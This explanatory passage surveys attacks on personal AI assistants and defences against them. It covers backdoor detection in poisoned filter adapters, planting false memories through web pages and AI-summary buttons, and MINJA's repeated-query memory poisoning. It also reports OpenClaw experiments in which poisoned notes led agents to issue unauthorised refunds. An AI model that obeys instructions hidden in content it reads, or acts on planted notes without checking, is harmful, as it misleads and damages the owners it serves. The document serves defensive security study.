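To detect a backdoor, Lelle puts various phrases in front of malicious texts and counts how often each one changes the filter's answer. A few phrases may change it almost every time in a poisoned adapter, while none has much effect in a clean one. The tester didn't need to guess the exact RFC reference used in the poisoning, because the filter reacted to almost any of them. When the phrases included other RFC references, this method separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones. When they included none, it caught 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the scoring method. The adapters it missed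 had been trained on only 15 to 19 poisoned examples, too few for a reliable backdoor.

The detector raised no false alarms, but only because Lelle set the threshold just above the scores of the four clean adapters. With only four, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as one in two. Another detector, which examines the adapter's weights without running the model, was perfect on the small model but only slightly better than guessing on the larger one, with an AUC of 0.65.

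Suspicious changes are easy to count in a filter because it has only two possible answers, but a general assistant can go wrong in many more ways, and the tester would have to guess both the trigger and the harmful behaviour. Further training on the owner's messages might weaken a backdoor, as clients' own training did in the experiments with a dishonest server, but Lelle's experiments don't test this because they end when the adapter is published.

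### How a web page becomes a saved note

Saved notes work without any training. *ZoneClaw* (2026) writes the starting text of a session as

C₀ = W ‖ u

where W is the saved notes, u is the user's request and ‖ means that one follows the other. The model reads both as one piece of text. Suppose the owner asks for a summary of a web page, and the page contains a sentence telling assistants to remember a certain shop as the best. If the model mistakes this for an instruction, it uses its note-saving tool. In the next session the sentence appears among the owner's real preferences, although the page is no longer open. A model that adapts to unlabelled inputs can also carry one input's influence forward, but there the attacker has to calculate pixels. Here, plain language is enough.

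Companies are already trying this on cloud assistants. Microsoft (2026) searched 60 days of links in e-mail traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to plant a recommendation. The prompts were typically hidden behind buttons offering an AI summary. Clicking such a button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to write the summary and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, some in health and finance. Free software makes these buttons easy to add.

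These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft did not measure how many succeeded. Some attacks reported earlier no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft's defences include filtering known patterns and separating the user's instructions from outside content. Separation is harder to apply to these buttons, because the planted text arrives in the box where the user normally types.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did measure the success of its attack, also with cloud models. The attack, MINJA, targets agents (assistants that carry out tasks in several steps) that save past questions with their reasoning and reuse the most similar ones as examples. The attacker asks ordinary questions about patient A, but adds a claim that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent saves its reasoning, and the attacker repeats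 the question with less and less of the added text until the memory holds normal-looking questions about A with reasoning that leads to B. When someone later asks about A, the agent copies that reasoning and may return B's prescription.

On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant such records succeeded, and the agents answered the later questions wrongly 76.8% of the time. The agents used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and all users shared one memory. A personal assistant has only one user, so this attacker would first have to take over the owner's account or get text into the memory another way.

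### Agents that keep their memory on the owner's computer

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly in early 2026, is closer to a personal assistant. It runs on the owner's computer, keeps its notes there, and can use e-mail and files. The language model is usually a cloud service, so OpenClaw sends the notes to that service in each session.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, installed it on a Mac Mini with four cloud models and tested twelve harmful actions, such as refunding customers without permission or e-mailing a passport scan to a stranger. In one case, a false note described batch refunds as the owner's routine. When a later message asked for the usual refunds, the agent issued them without checking, though it had asked for confirmation before the note was added.

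| Model | Harmful actions without poisoning | False note saved | Harmful actions once the note was saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 100% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 98.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 100% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

When Wang and colleagues combined saved notes with false statements made earlier in the same conversation, the whole attack succeeded 44 to 89% of the time. The last column is the strongest evidence, because it shows that these models rarely questioned their own notes. The middle column is weaker evidence about web pages, because the researchers sent their instructions through the owner's chat channel, where an agent is supposed to obey. Newer models may also behave differently.

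An agent can save false notes while its owner isn't watching. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes a file of background tasks that such agents load along with their notes. An agent that checks websites or messages on its own may read a stranger's text without the owner seeing it.

Wang and colleagues tried several defences. On Sonnet 4.5, adding safety facts to the notes, such as that refunds are irreversible, cut the success rate of false-memory attacks from 89.2% to 35.8%. Having the agent go through a checklist before each action cut it to 17.5%, but only if the agent loaded the checklist at the start of the session.

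They also told the agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing their notes and other files that describe the owner and the agent's role. Across the four models, this reduced the share of malicious changes that got through from 87% to 5%, but also the share of legitimate ones from 100% to about 6%, because the models could not tell the two apart. An owner could approve the legitimate changes, but would have to recognise them and put up with frequent questions.

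### Reading, deleting and retraining

Notes are much easier to steal than the contents of an adapter, because a thief can read them without a membership test. *ASTELD* (2026) reports that OpenClaw keeps its notes as plain text in the user's home folder. The security company Hudson Rock found that malicious software had copied such files from a victim's computer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life*, the files probably contained daily logs, calendar events and private messages. Encrypting the files would help if someone stole the computer, but would help less against software running in the owner's account while the files are unlocked.

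The same openness lets the owner look through the notes and delete false ones. Microsoft recommends doing this regularly, and Copilot has a settings page for it. But some false notes are hard to spot, such as a slightly wrong backup address among several real ones. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) found that OpenClaw also keeps pieces of its memory in a local database, so a deleted note could survive there until the software updates the database. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) proposes restoring the memory from an earlier saved state. This would remove any false note added since then, even one nobody has identified, but also everything else the assistant has learned in that time.

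An adapter doesn't store each message as a separate entry that can be deleted. If the owner wants to remove a message's influence, the reliable remedies are to discard the adapter or retrain it without that message. Retraining is possible only if the phone has kept the other messages. Keeping dated copies of the adapter would shorten retraining, since the phone could restart from the last copy made before the message arrived, but each copy is another file to protect.

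If an assistant stores both notes and an adapter, a false note can also affect the adapter. Suppose the note makes the assistant recommend one shop for months, and the phone then trains the adapter on those conversations. Deleting the note would not remove the preference from the adapter. Training only on text the owner typed would reduce this risk, and a record of which notes were active in each session would show which conversations to leave out when retraining.
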